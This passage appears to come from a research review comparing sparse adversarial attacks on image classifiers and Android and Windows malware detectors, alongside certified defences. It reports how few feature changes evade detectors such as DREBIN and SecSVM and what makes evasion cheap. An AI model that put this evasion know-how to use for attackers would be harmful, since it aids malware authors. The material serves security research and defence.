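| Goal | Each of nine chosen wrong labels | Any wrong label |
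| Statistic | Mean over successes | Median over all test images |
| Cap | 112 pixels | None |
| Network | LeNet, ordinary training | M1, trained to resist L2 and L∞ attacks |

The goal alone could explain a difference of this size. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the version of JSMA that uses probabilities changed 45 pixels on average for a random target and 17 for the easiest one, on the same network and images. The cap also lowers JSMA's figure. M1's training could raise or lower σ-zero's figure, since training against L2 and L∞ attacks doesn't necessarily help against attacks that change few pixels. The published numbers aren't enough to work out the combined effect.

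Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack also has a figure of 16 for MNIST, but that is a mean for random targets on an ordinary network, so it doesn't show that the attack matches σ-zero. JSMA's figure of 32 likewise doesn't show that it needs twice as many changes.

σ-zero would very probably beat JSMA in a fair test. Carlini and Wagner showed that JSMA often changes several times as many pixels as necessary, and σ-zero has done well against much newer attacks. But Cinà and colleagues didn't include JSMA among their eleven rivals, so the size of the gap is unknown.

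### Sparse attacks since σ-zero

More recent work challenges σ-zero's lead at fixed budgets. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks on CIFAR-10 networks when the number of changed pixels is limited. σ-zero and PGD₀ failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as sAA, which combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS. The paper also calls Sparse-PGD the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget, although σ-zero had beaten it in most of the tests by Cinà and colleagues.

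Part of the disagreement may come from the units. Cinà and colleagues counted colour values, so σ-zero gains nothing by concentrating its changes in a few pixels, although doing so would help it under a pixel budget. sAA also has an advantage because it combines three attacks and succeeds on an image if any of them does. The result is still a good reason not to rely on σ-zero alone when judging a network by pixel budgets.

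Sparse-PGD, as *SegPAR* (2026) describes it, differs from σ-zero by storing the positions of its changes separately from their sizes. It gives every position a continuous score, keeps the k highest-scoring positions, and uses gradients to adjust the scores and sizes. One version also uses gradients for positions outside the current k, which helps it escape a poor early choice. PGD₀ does not separate positions from sizes and tends to get stuck.

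*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents ATOS, a method that also uses a smooth substitute for the count. ATOS lets the researcher choose whether to count single colour values, whole pixels or groups of pixels, so the attack can minimise the same quantity that the researcher will report.

The choice of positions also matters for defences. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) studied networks trained on adversarial examples made in a single gradient step, which takes much less computation than a full attack. With an L0 limit, the single step often picked poor positions, and training could break down, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. They traced the difficulty to the network's error, which varies more abruptly under an L0 limit than under L1, L2 or L∞ limits. Smoothing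 the error during training prevented the breakdown and narrowed the gap to networks trained with slower, multi-step attacks.

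## Why few changes matter more for malware than for images

Someone who wants to fool an image classifier gains little from changing 30 pixels instead of 700, because editing one more pixel in an image file takes no extra effort. The original argument for changing few features was about malware. Near the end of their 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues wrote that altering fewer features makes attacks "much easier for input domains like malware executables", meaning malicious program files.

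The paper's experiments all used handwritten digits, so they don't test this belief. The two works it cites in support are about poisoning the grouping of malware by behaviour and evading network anomaly detectors. Both appeared before JSMA, so neither includes a test of whether the small number of features JSMA changes helps anyone evade a malware classifier.

### The argument in steps

Papernot and colleagues gave the argument in a single sentence. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

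1. Someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel slightly.
2. Malware features are often 0 or 1, and nobody can change a 0 slightly.
3. Each changed feature has to correspond to a change in a real program that still works.
4. So each further change adds work, or adds to the risk that something goes wrong.
5. So an attack that needs only a few changes is feasible where an attack that touches every feature is not.

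The statement about images is safe, as the success of the fast gradient sign method shows.

The conclusion that few changes matter more for malware could mean only that an attack that changes every feature is useless for malware, which is hard to dispute. Flipping every feature of an average malicious app in DREBIN, the collection of Android apps that Grosse and colleagues used, would leave it with more than 545,000 features, while no real app in the collection has even 10,000. The conclusion could also mean that fewer changes are always better for the attacker, so that changing 5 features is better than changing 15. Whether this stronger claim is true depends on whether each additional change puts the attacker at a disadvantage.

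### Distance between two lists of 0s and 1s

When every feature is 0 or 1, each entry of the perturbation is −1, 0 or 1. The absolute value and the square of a changed entry are both 1, so

L0 = L1 = L2² = the number of changed features,

and L∞ is 1 as soon as anything changes.

| Features changed | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 20 | 1 |

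L0, L1 and L2 can rank the same two image perturbations in opposite orders, but they always agree on which of two perturbations is larger when the features are 0/1. Changing k such features gives L0 = L1 = k and L2 = √k, so the effective support, L1² / L2², is also k.

When each feature is either 0 or 1, L∞ doesn't measure how much of the app changed. A limit below 1 forbids every change, and a limit of 1 allows any app to turn into any other. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, chose L0 for this reason. Grosse and colleagues also rejected L∞ but described their limit as an L1 limit. Li, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *HashTran-DNN*, used the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two lists differ. L0, L1 and the Hamming distance give the same number for any pair of apps.

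For images, the count's main weakness is that it leaves out how much each pixel changed. Malware doesn't have this problem, but the count still omits which features changed and whether the attacker added or removed them.

### Small changes do not survive rounding

Attacks designed for images produce values such as 0.3, which mean nothing for a feature that an app either has or lacks. Researchers who apply these attacks to malware have to round the results. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured the effect of this rounding.

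They used 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious, and described each by the 10,000 most frequent features of the DREBIN type. They ran two attacks from image research. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack tends to make many small changes, while σ-zero makes a few large ones. They then compared three ways of rounding:

- A fixed threshold turns values of 0.5 or more into 1 and the rest into 0.
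- Random rounding turns 0.7 into 1 with a probability of 70%.
- Their own method takes the features in order of how far the attack moved them and switches them one at a time, stopping once the detector gives the wrong label.

The table gives success rates for the new method and the better of the two older ones. The first detector is an ordinary network, and the other three have defences against attacks.

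| Detector | σ-zero, new rounding | σ-zero, older rounding | L2 attack, new rounding | L2 attack, older rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 94.88% | 100% | 49.45% |
| AT-rFGSM | 85.95% | 78.64% | 68.36% | 26.10% |
| AT-MaxMA | 92.56% | 81.31% | 65.37% | 37.18% |
| PAD-SMA | 79.64% | 69.91% | 36.82% | 8.25% |

Rounding with the older methods undid about half of the L2 attack's successes on the ordinary network, compared with about 5% of σ-zero's. Better rounding fixed this for the L2 attack on that network, but not on the defended detectors. This is good evidence for the contrast between images and malware. A change of 0.1 to every pixel adds up across an image, but rounding removes most of that change when each feature must be 0 or 1.

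Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's results are weaker evidence for keeping the number of changes low. They also tested projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and isn't designed to change few features. With no limit on the number of changes, the L2 version of PGD fooled AT-rFGSM 89.21% of the time and PAD-SMA 79.90% of the time, slightly more often than σ-zero. An attack on 0/1 features has to make full changes, but it doesn't have to make few of them when the number is unlimited.

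Not all malware features are 0 or 1, either. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes features of executables that include the number of sections in a file, the number of functions it imports and the entropy of a section, which measures how disordered its bytes are. A count can go from 200 to 201, and an entropy can change by a small fraction. An L0 count records one changed feature whether a file imports one extra function or a thousand. The 2015 sentence by Papernot and colleagues was about executables, so the step about 0/1 features doesn't cover everything they had in mind.

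### What a working program allows

Unlike a pixel, a feature of an app may reflect something the app needs in order to work. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, point out that removing some features would stop an app from working, while adding them would leave its behaviour unchanged. One removal can therefore do more harm than twenty additions, but a count of changed features doesn't distinguish removals from additions.

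Grosse and colleagues therefore let the attacker only add features, and only those they expected not to interfere with the rest of the app. In at least one later test, allowing only additions did not lower the attacker's success rate. On a network with 500 DREBIN features, Podschwadt and Takabi found that an attack limited to additions got 32.8% of malware labelled harmless, compared with 25.4% for removing features and 27.0% for alternating between the two. An attacker allowed to do both could still use only additions, so the 27.0% must reflect a poor search rather than a limit on what the attacker could achieve.

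The weakest part of the argument is the claim that each further change adds work or risk. Grosse and colleagues permitted certain additions partly because they were easy to make. If twenty easy additions take about as much effort as one, the number of changes doesn't measure effort.

Even if a heavily altered app still works, it may look unlike any real app, and a defender can watch for that. Li and colleagues distinguish small perturbations from large ones for this reason, and part of their defence rejects inputs that lie far from the training data. Similarly, Grosse and colleagues set a limit of 20 additions to keep the app's size typical, not because of how much work more additions would take.

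An app with a typical number of features can still look unusual, since 20 additions could form a combination that no real app has. Conversely, the "mimicry" attack described by Li and colleagues can change many features and still produce an app that looks normal, because it alters malware to resemble one chosen harmless app as closely as possible.

### JSMA on DREBIN in 2016

Grosse and colleagues ran an early test of JSMA on malware. Two of them, Papernot and McDaniel, had also worked on the 2015 paper. The group knew of no public malware detector that used a neural network on features of this kind, so they trained their own on DREBIN, a 2014 collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. Because malware makes up only about 4% of the collection, they raised its share in the training batches, trying several proportions.

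The malware version of JSMA picks single features instead of pairs. It uses the network's probabilities, which avoids the problem that pairs were meant to solve. In each round, the attack adds the permitted feature with the largest derivative for the "harmless" class, then recomputes the derivatives. It stops when the label changes, it has added 20 features, or no permitted addition would help.

Their standard network had two hidden layers of 200 units each. When 40% of each training batch was malware, the attack made the network miss 64.01% of the malware it had previously detected, with an average of 14.84 additions. The network missed 8.13% of malware before the attack, so its detection rate fell from about 92% to about 33%.

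The paper doesn't say whether the average of 14.84 includes failed attempts. It probably does, because the averages are closest to 20 on the networks where the attack fails most often. If every failure counts as 20, the successful attempts needed about 12 additions on average.

The results varied widely among the 35 networks they attacked. These five show the range:

| Units in the hidden layers | Malware share in training | Detected malware relabelled harmless | Average additions |
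|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.5 | 84.05% | 11.48 |
| 200 and 200 | 0.4 | 64.01% | 14.84 |
| 200 and 10 | 0.3 | 50.07% | 14.96 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.5 | 40.97% | 17.64 |
| 200 and 10 | 0.4 | 35.31% | 17.79 |

The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 50%, but its results table lists three networks with lower rates, down to 35.31%. Grosse and colleagues found no rule connecting a network's layout to its resistance. For the standard layout with malware shares of 0.3 to 0.5, the rates are between 63% and 69%, the range they kept when they revised the paper in 2017.

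### Why 64% and 97% are not a fair comparison

Grosse and colleagues attribute their lower success rate, compared with 97% on digits, to the challenge inherent in malware detection. But the two tasks were very different. The attack on digits could change up to 112 of 784 pixels and had to make the network give each image each of nine wrong labels in turn. The attack on apps could add at most 20 features and had only one wrong label to produce. The networks and data also differed. It is not known how often the attack on apps would have succeeded if it could have added up to 112 features.

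Another of their experiments suggests that restrictions on the attack explain part of the gap. The attack could only add features from an app's manifest, the file that declares its components and the permissions it requests, and these features make up about 43% of the vocabulary. When Grosse and colleagues trained networks on manifest features alone, the attack could add any feature the network used, and its success rate rose to as much as 99%. The comparison isn't clean, because those networks also had less information to work with, but the high success rate shows that the attack isn't difficult simply because the task is malware detection.

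Cutting the number of features mostly made the networks easier to fool, although the researchers had hoped it would make this harder by leaving the attacker fewer options. When they kept at most about 1,600 of the most informative features, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed about 12.5 additions instead of 15. They attribute this to each remaining feature having more influence on the label, so that each addition has more effect.

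Two other defences gave mixed results:

- **Distillation** lowered the success rate to as little as 38.5%, while the average number of additions stayed between 14 and 16. On digits, distillation had mainly stopped JSMA by shrinking its gradients to zero. The attack on apps gives up when it finds no positive derivative, so some of the improvement may have the same cause.
- **Training on adversarial examples** is harder to judge. For the network with a malware share of 0.3, Grosse and colleagues report a drop from 73% to 67% after adding 100 adversarial examples. Their main results give 63.08% for a network of that description, and measured from there, 67% would be a rise.

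In all these experiments, the attack switched 0s to 1s in a feature vector, and the network classified the new vector. The results therefore show that changing a handful of 0/1 features can alter a neural malware detector's output, much as changing a handful of pixels can alter a digit classifier's. They don't compare the effort an attacker would need to make 15 changes with the effort needed to make 150, which is the subject of the 2015 claim.

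### Many changes can do worse than few

Podschwadt and Takabi repeated the attack with a budget of 25 additions and compared it with several other attacks. They trained one network on the 500 DREBIN features that best separated malware from harmless apps. Without any attack, the network missed 5.6% of malware.

| Attack | Average features changed | Malware labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA, as adapted by Grosse and colleagues | 1.89 | 32.8% |
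| Fast gradient sign method in several steps, rounded | 7.16 | 15.0% |
| MalGAN | 227.46 | 0.0% |

MalGAN uses a second neural network to generate the altered vectors and has no way of limiting the number of changes. It changed nearly half of the 500 features, yet the detector missed less of the altered malware than of the original. Adding features at random raised the share of missed malware only from 5.6% to 6.0%. The label depends on which features change, and a large set of changes can include many that make the detector more likely to flag the file as malware.

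The average of 1.89 changes does not show that two changes are usually enough, because JSMA failed on about two thirds of the malware. If each failure had used all 25 allowed changes, the average would be above 16. Either the average excludes the failures, or the attack stopped early on them because no further addition seemed to help.

On a second collection, with 398 apps and 330 features, JSMA succeeded every time with an average of 13.57 changes, and MalGAN succeeded 77.1% of the time with about 164. MalGAN's test set held only about 50 malicious apps, but the result shows that an attack that changes very many features can succeed. A feature-vector test alone can't rule out such attacks; that also requires a reason why 164 changes would be harder to make than 14.

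### Android detectors at stated budgets

According to *More Is Never Less* (2026), linear, tree-based and neural detectors all still use the 0/1 representation, and researchers now have newer data, including 224,965 dated apps from Google Play. Attacks have improved since 2016, so the old success rates are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve against the same kind of network.

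Jafari and Shameli-Sendi built an attack called σ-binary for binary features. It uses the same smooth approximation of the number of changes as σ-zero, but rounds the result at every step and keeps the valid vector with the fewest changes. It assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Against an ordinary network and four defences that add a second model to flag altered apps, more than 90% of attempts succeeded with fewer than 10 changes, and all succeeded within 20. An attacker who knows about the second model, which is meant to catch unusual inputs, can include it in the search.

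PAD-SMA, the strongest defence they tested, combines a second model of this kind with training on adversarial examples. Here the budget made a large difference:

| Changes allowed | σ-binary's success rate against PAD-SMA |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 36.34% |
| 50 | 89.79% |
| No limit | 94.56% |

In earlier tests, PAD-SMA kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 attacks with no limit on changes, so fewer than 16.55% of those attempts succeeded. A defence may look strong only because it was tested against weak attacks, as happened with defensive distillation on handwritten digits.

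A competition at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning used a much longer list of 1,461,078 features and more recent apps. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The organisers tested them on apps from 2020 to 2022, including 1,250 malicious ones. The attacker in this test knew the features and could query the detector without limit and see its confidence scores, but did not know its internal workings. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who won with their detector DeepTrust, report these detection rates, including two standard tree-based methods that they added for comparison:

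| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Random forest | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| XGBoost | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DREBIN, here meaning the detector that came with the original collection, caught 966 of the 1,250 malicious apps before the attack. It caught six after 25 changes, one after 50 and none after 100. DeepTrust did far better, but about 45% of the malware it had detected evaded it after 25 changes, and about 75% did after 100.

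The organisers also required entrants to mislabel no more than 1% of harmless apps. Without such a rule, a detector could resist every attack by labelling every app as malware. One of the networks inside DeepTrust, when used alone, caught 47.0% of malware after 25 changes, more than DeepTrust itself, but it would not have qualified because it mislabelled 1.7% of harmless apps.

### Why some detectors take more changes to fool

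Comparing DREBIN with SecSVM shows how a defender can raise the number of changes an attacker needs. Both are linear detectors, which add up the weights of the features an app has and flag the app if the total is above a threshold. To evade such a detector with as few changes as possible, an attacker makes the changes that lower the total most.

Suppose an app's total is 3.2 above the threshold. If one available change lowers it by 3.5, that change is enough. If the weights are more even and no change lowers the total by more than 0.5, the attacker needs at least seven changes. SecSVM's training spreads the weights this way. The same reasoning is consistent with the 2016 finding that networks with fewer, more influential features were easier to fool.

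*DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that attackers with full knowledge of the detector always evaded DREBIN and SecSVM, changing an average of 1.0 features for DREBIN and 6.2 for SecSVM. Tests whose smallest budget is 25 changed features therefore can't measure how few changes are needed to evade DREBIN. They can still distinguish between stronger detectors, provided the attack is good enough to find the changes that work.

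A detector that takes more changes to fool in these tests does respond differently to its input, but this hinders an attacker only if the extra changes are hard to make. An attacker facing PAD-SMA would do far better with 50 changes than with 9, and would make the other 41 if they took no effort. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also caution that an altered feature vector may fool a detector even though no working app would produce it. The competition had a separate track in which the attacker had to alter the apps themselves.

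## When the number of changes is not the attacker's cost

Removing one feature can stop a program from working, while many additions do no harm, so an attacker who wants to save effort won't always make the fewest changes. The smallest number of changes that fools a detector can therefore be a poor guide to how hard the detector is to evade.

### Giving each change a price

Suppose a malicious app's total is 2.0 above a linear detector's threshold. The attacker has two options, with invented figures:

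| Option | Features changed | Fall in the total | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a feature the app relies on | 1 | 2.4 | 40 hours |
| Add four features the app ignores | 4 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 4 × 1 = 4 hours |

Both options evade the detector. An attacker who minimises the number of changes would choose the removal, although it takes ten times as much work. If the app could never work without that feature, no amount of work could remove it without breaking the app, but the removal would still count as one change.

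Researchers put prices on features well before anyone made adversarial images for neural networks. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, studied attackers who try to get past classifiers such as spam filters, and defined a linear cost function:

cost = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If every feature is 0 or 1 and every aᵢ is 1, the formula gives the L0 count. Anyone who uses the count as a measure of effort is therefore assuming that all changes cost the same.

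The work each change takes also affects how good a defence looks. Suppose the developer retrains the detector so that no single change can lower the total by more than 0.3, and the app is still 2.0 above the threshold. The attacker now needs at least seven changes instead of one, so the detector is seven times harder to evade when measured by the number of changes. But if the attacker can find seven additions that take an hour each, the least work needed rises only from 4 hours to 7, which is less than double.

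A list of how much effort each change takes leaves out work that doesn't depend on the number of changes. If an attacker spends 40 hours writing software that makes each change in a second, five changes take 40 hours and 5 seconds, and 500 take 40 hours and about 8 minutes. The list also works only if an attacker can change one feature without changing others, which is often impossible in a program.

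### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the vectors a classifier receives (the feature space) from the real objects they represent (the problem space). A feature mapping φ turns an app z into a vector x = φ(z). This mapping usually has no inverse, because many apps can share a vector and some vectors match no working app. An attacker with a vector that evades the detector must still find an app that produces it.

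A real attack has to meet four requirements. The table gives examples for images and programs.

| Requirement | Image | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations: the attacker can make the change | Any pixel can take any value from 0 to 255 | Often additions only |
| Preserved semantics: the object keeps its meaning or function | A limit on the size of δ | Tests of what the program does |
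| Plausibility: the object looks genuine to a person | A limit on the size of δ | An analyst's inspection |
| Robustness to preprocessing: the change survives automatic cleaning | Compression and filtering | Removal of unused code |

For images, researchers use the limit on distortion to cover the second and third requirements. For programs, the limit covers neither, so each needs its own check. The check on function cannot be complete, because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define preserved semantics as passing a chosen set of tests.

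The fourth requirement deals with artefacts, the traces an attack leaves behind. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise the additions that Grosse and colleagues allowed, because a defender could detect permissions that an app declares but never uses and delete them before classification. The attack's count would still include the deleted changes, but they would no longer help the attacker.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove two results that connect the spaces. A real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the vector fools the classifier. If such a change exists and the attacker can alter the object to produce any permitted vector, a real attack must exist. Programs generally don't meet this second condition, but image files do, because anyone can set each pixel separately.

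### One planned change, several realised ones

Adding one feature to a working program often brings others with it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They write the altered vector as

x′ = x + δ + η,

where δ is the planned change and η contains everything else that changed to keep the program valid and realistic. The planned count is the number of nonzero entries in δ, and the realised count is the number in δ + η.

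Suppose an attacker wants to add feature A, which would lower a detector's total by 0.8. In a working app, A always comes with B, which raises the total by 0.5, and C, which lowers it by 0.1, so the total falls by only 0.4. The planned count is 1 and the realised count is 3. If the attacker then adds feature D, which also needs B and C, only D is new. The planned count rises to 2 and the realised count to 4, so the realised count is not a fixed multiple of the planned count.

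Side effects can help or hinder the attacker because they arise from what the program requires, not from the detector's weights. The same addition can also have different side effects in different apps.

### What the Android experiments measured

Pierazzi and colleagues tested these ideas on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, including 17,625 malicious ones. Their attacker had full knowledge of the detector and altered the apps themselves, but could only add to them. They attacked DREBIN and SecSVM, the linear detector whose more even weights force an attacker to change more features. SecSVM's resistance came with a considerable loss of detection. Before the attack, it caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), while DREBIN caught 5,330 (90%).

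The attack evaded both detectors every time, excluding apps on which the research software failed. Evading SecSVM took more changed features, as expected, but altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Apps altered to evade SecSVM were also similar in size and related statistics to those altered to evade DREBIN, and most stayed within the range of harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort by the size of the perturbation overestimates SecSVM's robustness. The timings support this for an attacker who already has the software, but they don't include the work of writing it.

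*DroidBreaker* retested the attack in 2026 and compared the planned number of feature changes with the number actually made. The original code could build only four of 100 altered apps for DREBIN and none for SecSVM. After the researchers repaired the code, the attack again evaded both detectors every time. For comparison, the averages below include an attack that changes only the feature vector and has no side effects.

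| Features changed, on average | DREBIN | SecSVM | SecSVM ÷ DREBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the vector alone | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Attack on apps, planned | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Attack on apps, realised | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

The planned figures already include the foreseeable side effects. Unforeseen ones added about 16 features for DREBIN and 13 for SecSVM, which hid most of the difference between the two detectors. Evading SecSVM takes six times as many changes as evading DREBIN when the attacker edits a vector, but only 1.3 times as many when this attack alters an app.

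The attack also changed far more of each app than either feature count suggests. It altered an average of 913.5 components per app, such as classes, permissions and network addresses, and made the files about 24% larger. Most of these changes did not affect the features the detectors used, presumably because the detectors used only 10,000 selected features. With a detector that used more features, the count for the same app might have been much higher.

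But an attack can alter real apps without large side effects. The one that *DroidBreaker* introduces evaded both detectors with the same average numbers of changes as the attack on vectors. It changed 8.6 components per app and added 0.17% to the file size. The gap between planned and realised counts thus depends heavily on the attacker's software. These figures come from researchers comparing their own attack with a rival, but the rival's high realised count fits what Pierazzi and colleagues had said about side effects.

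A defender can try to make the easy changes useless instead of raising the number of changes an attacker needs. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss monotonic classifiers, in which adding a feature can never make a file look less malicious. In the invented example, the attacker would have to use the removal instead, so the least work would rise from 4 hours to 40 while the smallest count stayed at one. A researcher who measured only the count would see no improvement. The drawback is lower accuracy. In an earlier test on Windows malware, monotonic classifiers flagged many harmless files, and their detection rate was 13% lower on average.

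### Whether more changes break more apps

According to the 2015 argument, each further change to a program adds work or increases the risk that something goes wrong. Testing the claim about risk requires running the altered apps. Pierazzi and colleagues had checked that their altered apps installed and started. *DroidBreaker* went further and compared how altered apps and their originals behaved on a phone.

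| Attack | Installed | Ran without fatal errors | Behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DroidBreaker* | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, partly repaired | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, fully repaired | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE, an attack from 2020 | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the fully repaired attack. Either way, every app in the table would have passed a test that checked only installation, including 50 that could not run. A low count of changed features means little if the researchers never checked that the altered program works.

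Attacks that changed more components did not always break more apps. In a separate experiment, the DroidBreaker attack had no access to the detector's internals and could only submit apps and read the score. It changed about 330 components per app instead of 8.6, but again 46 of 50 apps behaved like their originals. The researchers blame the failures in both experiments on their unpacking and monitoring software. Fifty apps is a small sample, and the two experiments used different sets of detectors.

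A rival attack, AdvDroidZero, changed thousands of components, and only 28 of 50 apps behaved as before. The number of changes could explain these failures, but the attacks also make different kinds of changes, and *DroidBreaker* attributes the failures mainly to how AdvDroidZero adds code. The evidence is consistent with the risk of breaking an app depending more on the kind of change than on the number.

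### Bytes and queries as measures of size

Researchers who attack detectors that read a Windows program's raw bytes usually report how many bytes they changed or added. Pierazzi and colleagues describe one such attack, published by Kolosnjaji and colleagues in 2018, which only added bytes at the end of a file. These bytes did not affect the program, so adding 10,000 would have taken hardly more work than adding ten. A defender could undo the attack by removing redundant bytes, however many there were.

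Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, compared attacks by how often they evaded a detector and how many bytes they inserted. Their new attacks evaded most of the detectors by changing roughly 2% of the input bytes. For a file that fills the input, 2% is about 20,000 bytes for the tested neural networks that read up to 1 MB and about 2,000 for those that read up to 100 KB. Another detector received 2,381 features computed from the file, and the number of changed bytes doesn't determine how many of those features change. The same altered file can therefore have a different number of changed input features for each detector.

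The position of the changed bytes also matters. All the attacks worked well against MalConv, the network with the 1 MB limit, whose output depends little on where in a file a pattern occurs. Only some worked well against the other network, whose output does depend on position. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that this difference is why the second network is more resistant. If they are right, two attacks that insert the same number of bytes can have very different chances of success.

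A byte count also leaves out the computation needed to check that the program still runs. Some earlier attacks made riskier changes and ran each candidate in a test environment to discard those that had stopped working. Demetrio and colleagues used only changes designed to preserve the program's behaviour, so they didn't need this test. An attack that tests each candidate could change fewer bytes and still take much more computing time.

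If an attacker doesn't know how a detector works, the number of queries may matter more than the number of changes, because each query takes time and gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. *DroidBreaker* reports the number of queries alongside other measures for its experiment in which the attacker lacks this knowledge. In cells with two figures, the first is for an older collection of apps and the second is for a newer one.

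| Measure | *DroidBreaker* | AdvDroidZero |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 10 queries | 96% / 85% | 69% / 11% |
| Success within 40 queries | 96% / 92% | 84% / 31% |
| Average components changed | 337 / 328 | 3,817 / 9,317 |
| Average growth in file size | 0.65% | about 12% |
| Apps that behaved as before | 92% | 56% |

All the measures favour the same attack here, so counting components alone would have ranked the two attacks correctly. The success rates don't account for broken apps. The researchers multiply each rate by the share of apps that still worked, which lowers AdvDroidZero's 84% to about 48%.

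The DroidBreaker attack needed only a few queries but made many more changes than it did with full knowledge of the detector. This trade-off makes sense for an attacker who can make changes more easily than queries. A researcher who judged the attack only by the number of changes would treat it as a weakness.

*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) also measures effort by attempts. Its attack uses large language models to choose changes to DREBIN-style features and reached a success rate of up to 97% with an average of three attempts per app. This average can't be compared with the 15 additions that Grosse and colleagues reported, because one attempt may change one feature or many.

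### When a low count is evidence of an easy attack

The number of changes is a fair measure of relative effort if each change takes about the same amount of work. Grosse and colleagues came close to this by restricting the attack to a permitted set of additions. Five of these additions are probably less work than fifteen, provided that they have few side effects and a defender can't strip them out. Pixels also take equal effort to change, but that effort is close to zero, so the count can rank attacks on images without measuring effort.

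The number of changes can still show which of two attacks takes less work, even if some changes take longer than others. If every change takes between p and P hours, then k changes take between kp and kP hours. A smaller set of changes is certain to take less time than a larger one if the larger has more than P/p times as many. When no change takes more than twice as long as another, five changes always take less time than eleven. In the invented example, a change takes between 1 and 40 hours, so a single change is certain to take less time than a set only if the set has at least 41 changes.

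A defender may also prefer to count changes because nobody knows how much effort each one really takes, which depends on the attacker's skill and software. The first result of Pierazzi and colleagues implies that if no permitted feature vector within k changes of the original fools a detector, then no real program whose features differ from the original's in at most k places does either, however hard it is to make. A certificate can prove this without a model of the attacker's effort. It guarantees that an attack takes a minimum amount of work only if even the easiest change takes some effort.

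A low count is good evidence of an easy attack if the researchers counted the features of finished programs, confirmed that the programs still worked, and used changes that an attacker could easily make and a defender could not easily remove. The average of 1.0 for DREBIN meets the first two conditions fairly well, since it comes from altered apps and nearly all of those tested behaved like their originals. The 15 additions reported by Grosse and colleagues are weaker evidence because the researchers changed only feature vectors. A high count does not prove that an attack is difficult. SecSVM forced the attacker to change more features, but software made the changes, usually in less than two minutes.

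## Guarantees stated as a number of changed features

An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest number of changes that fools a classifier. A certificate gives a lower bound, by proving that no change to r or fewer features alters the label. If m is the smallest number of changes that would work on an input, then

r < m ≤ a,

where a is the fewest changes any attack has found. Better attacks, such as σ-zero, lower a, and better certificates raise r. The two numbers only bracket m if they come from the same classifier.

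Checking every possible change would take far too long. The methods below instead build a classifier that decides by majority vote, because it is possible to calculate how many votes a few changes can affect.

### Hiding most of the pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify an image as follows (k here is the number of visible pixels, not a budget):

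1. Choose k of the image's M pixels at random and hide all the others.
2. Let a network trained on such images label the result.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most common label.

Levine and Feizi encode each greyscale pixel as two numbers, its brightness s and 1 − s, so that the network can distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. White is (1, 0), black is (0, 1) and a hidden pixel is (0, 0).

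Suppose an attacker changes r pixels. Any copy in which all r are hidden is identical to a copy of the original image, so its label stays the same. Only copies that show at least one changed pixel can get a different label, and the chance of such a copy is

Δ = 1 − C(M − r, k) / C(M, k),

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of M. For an MNIST digit with M = 784, k = 45 and r = 8, the fraction works out as

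739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.62,

so Δ is about 0.38. In the worst case, all of these copies gave the right label before the attack and give the same wrong label after it. The right label then loses 38 percentage points of the vote. To be sure of keeping more than half, it needs more than 88% of the vote to begin with.

| Changed pixels (r) | Δ | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 56% |
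| 4 | 0.21 | 71% |
| 8 | 0.38 | 88% |
| 11 | 0.48 | 98% |
| 12 | 0.51 | No share is enough |

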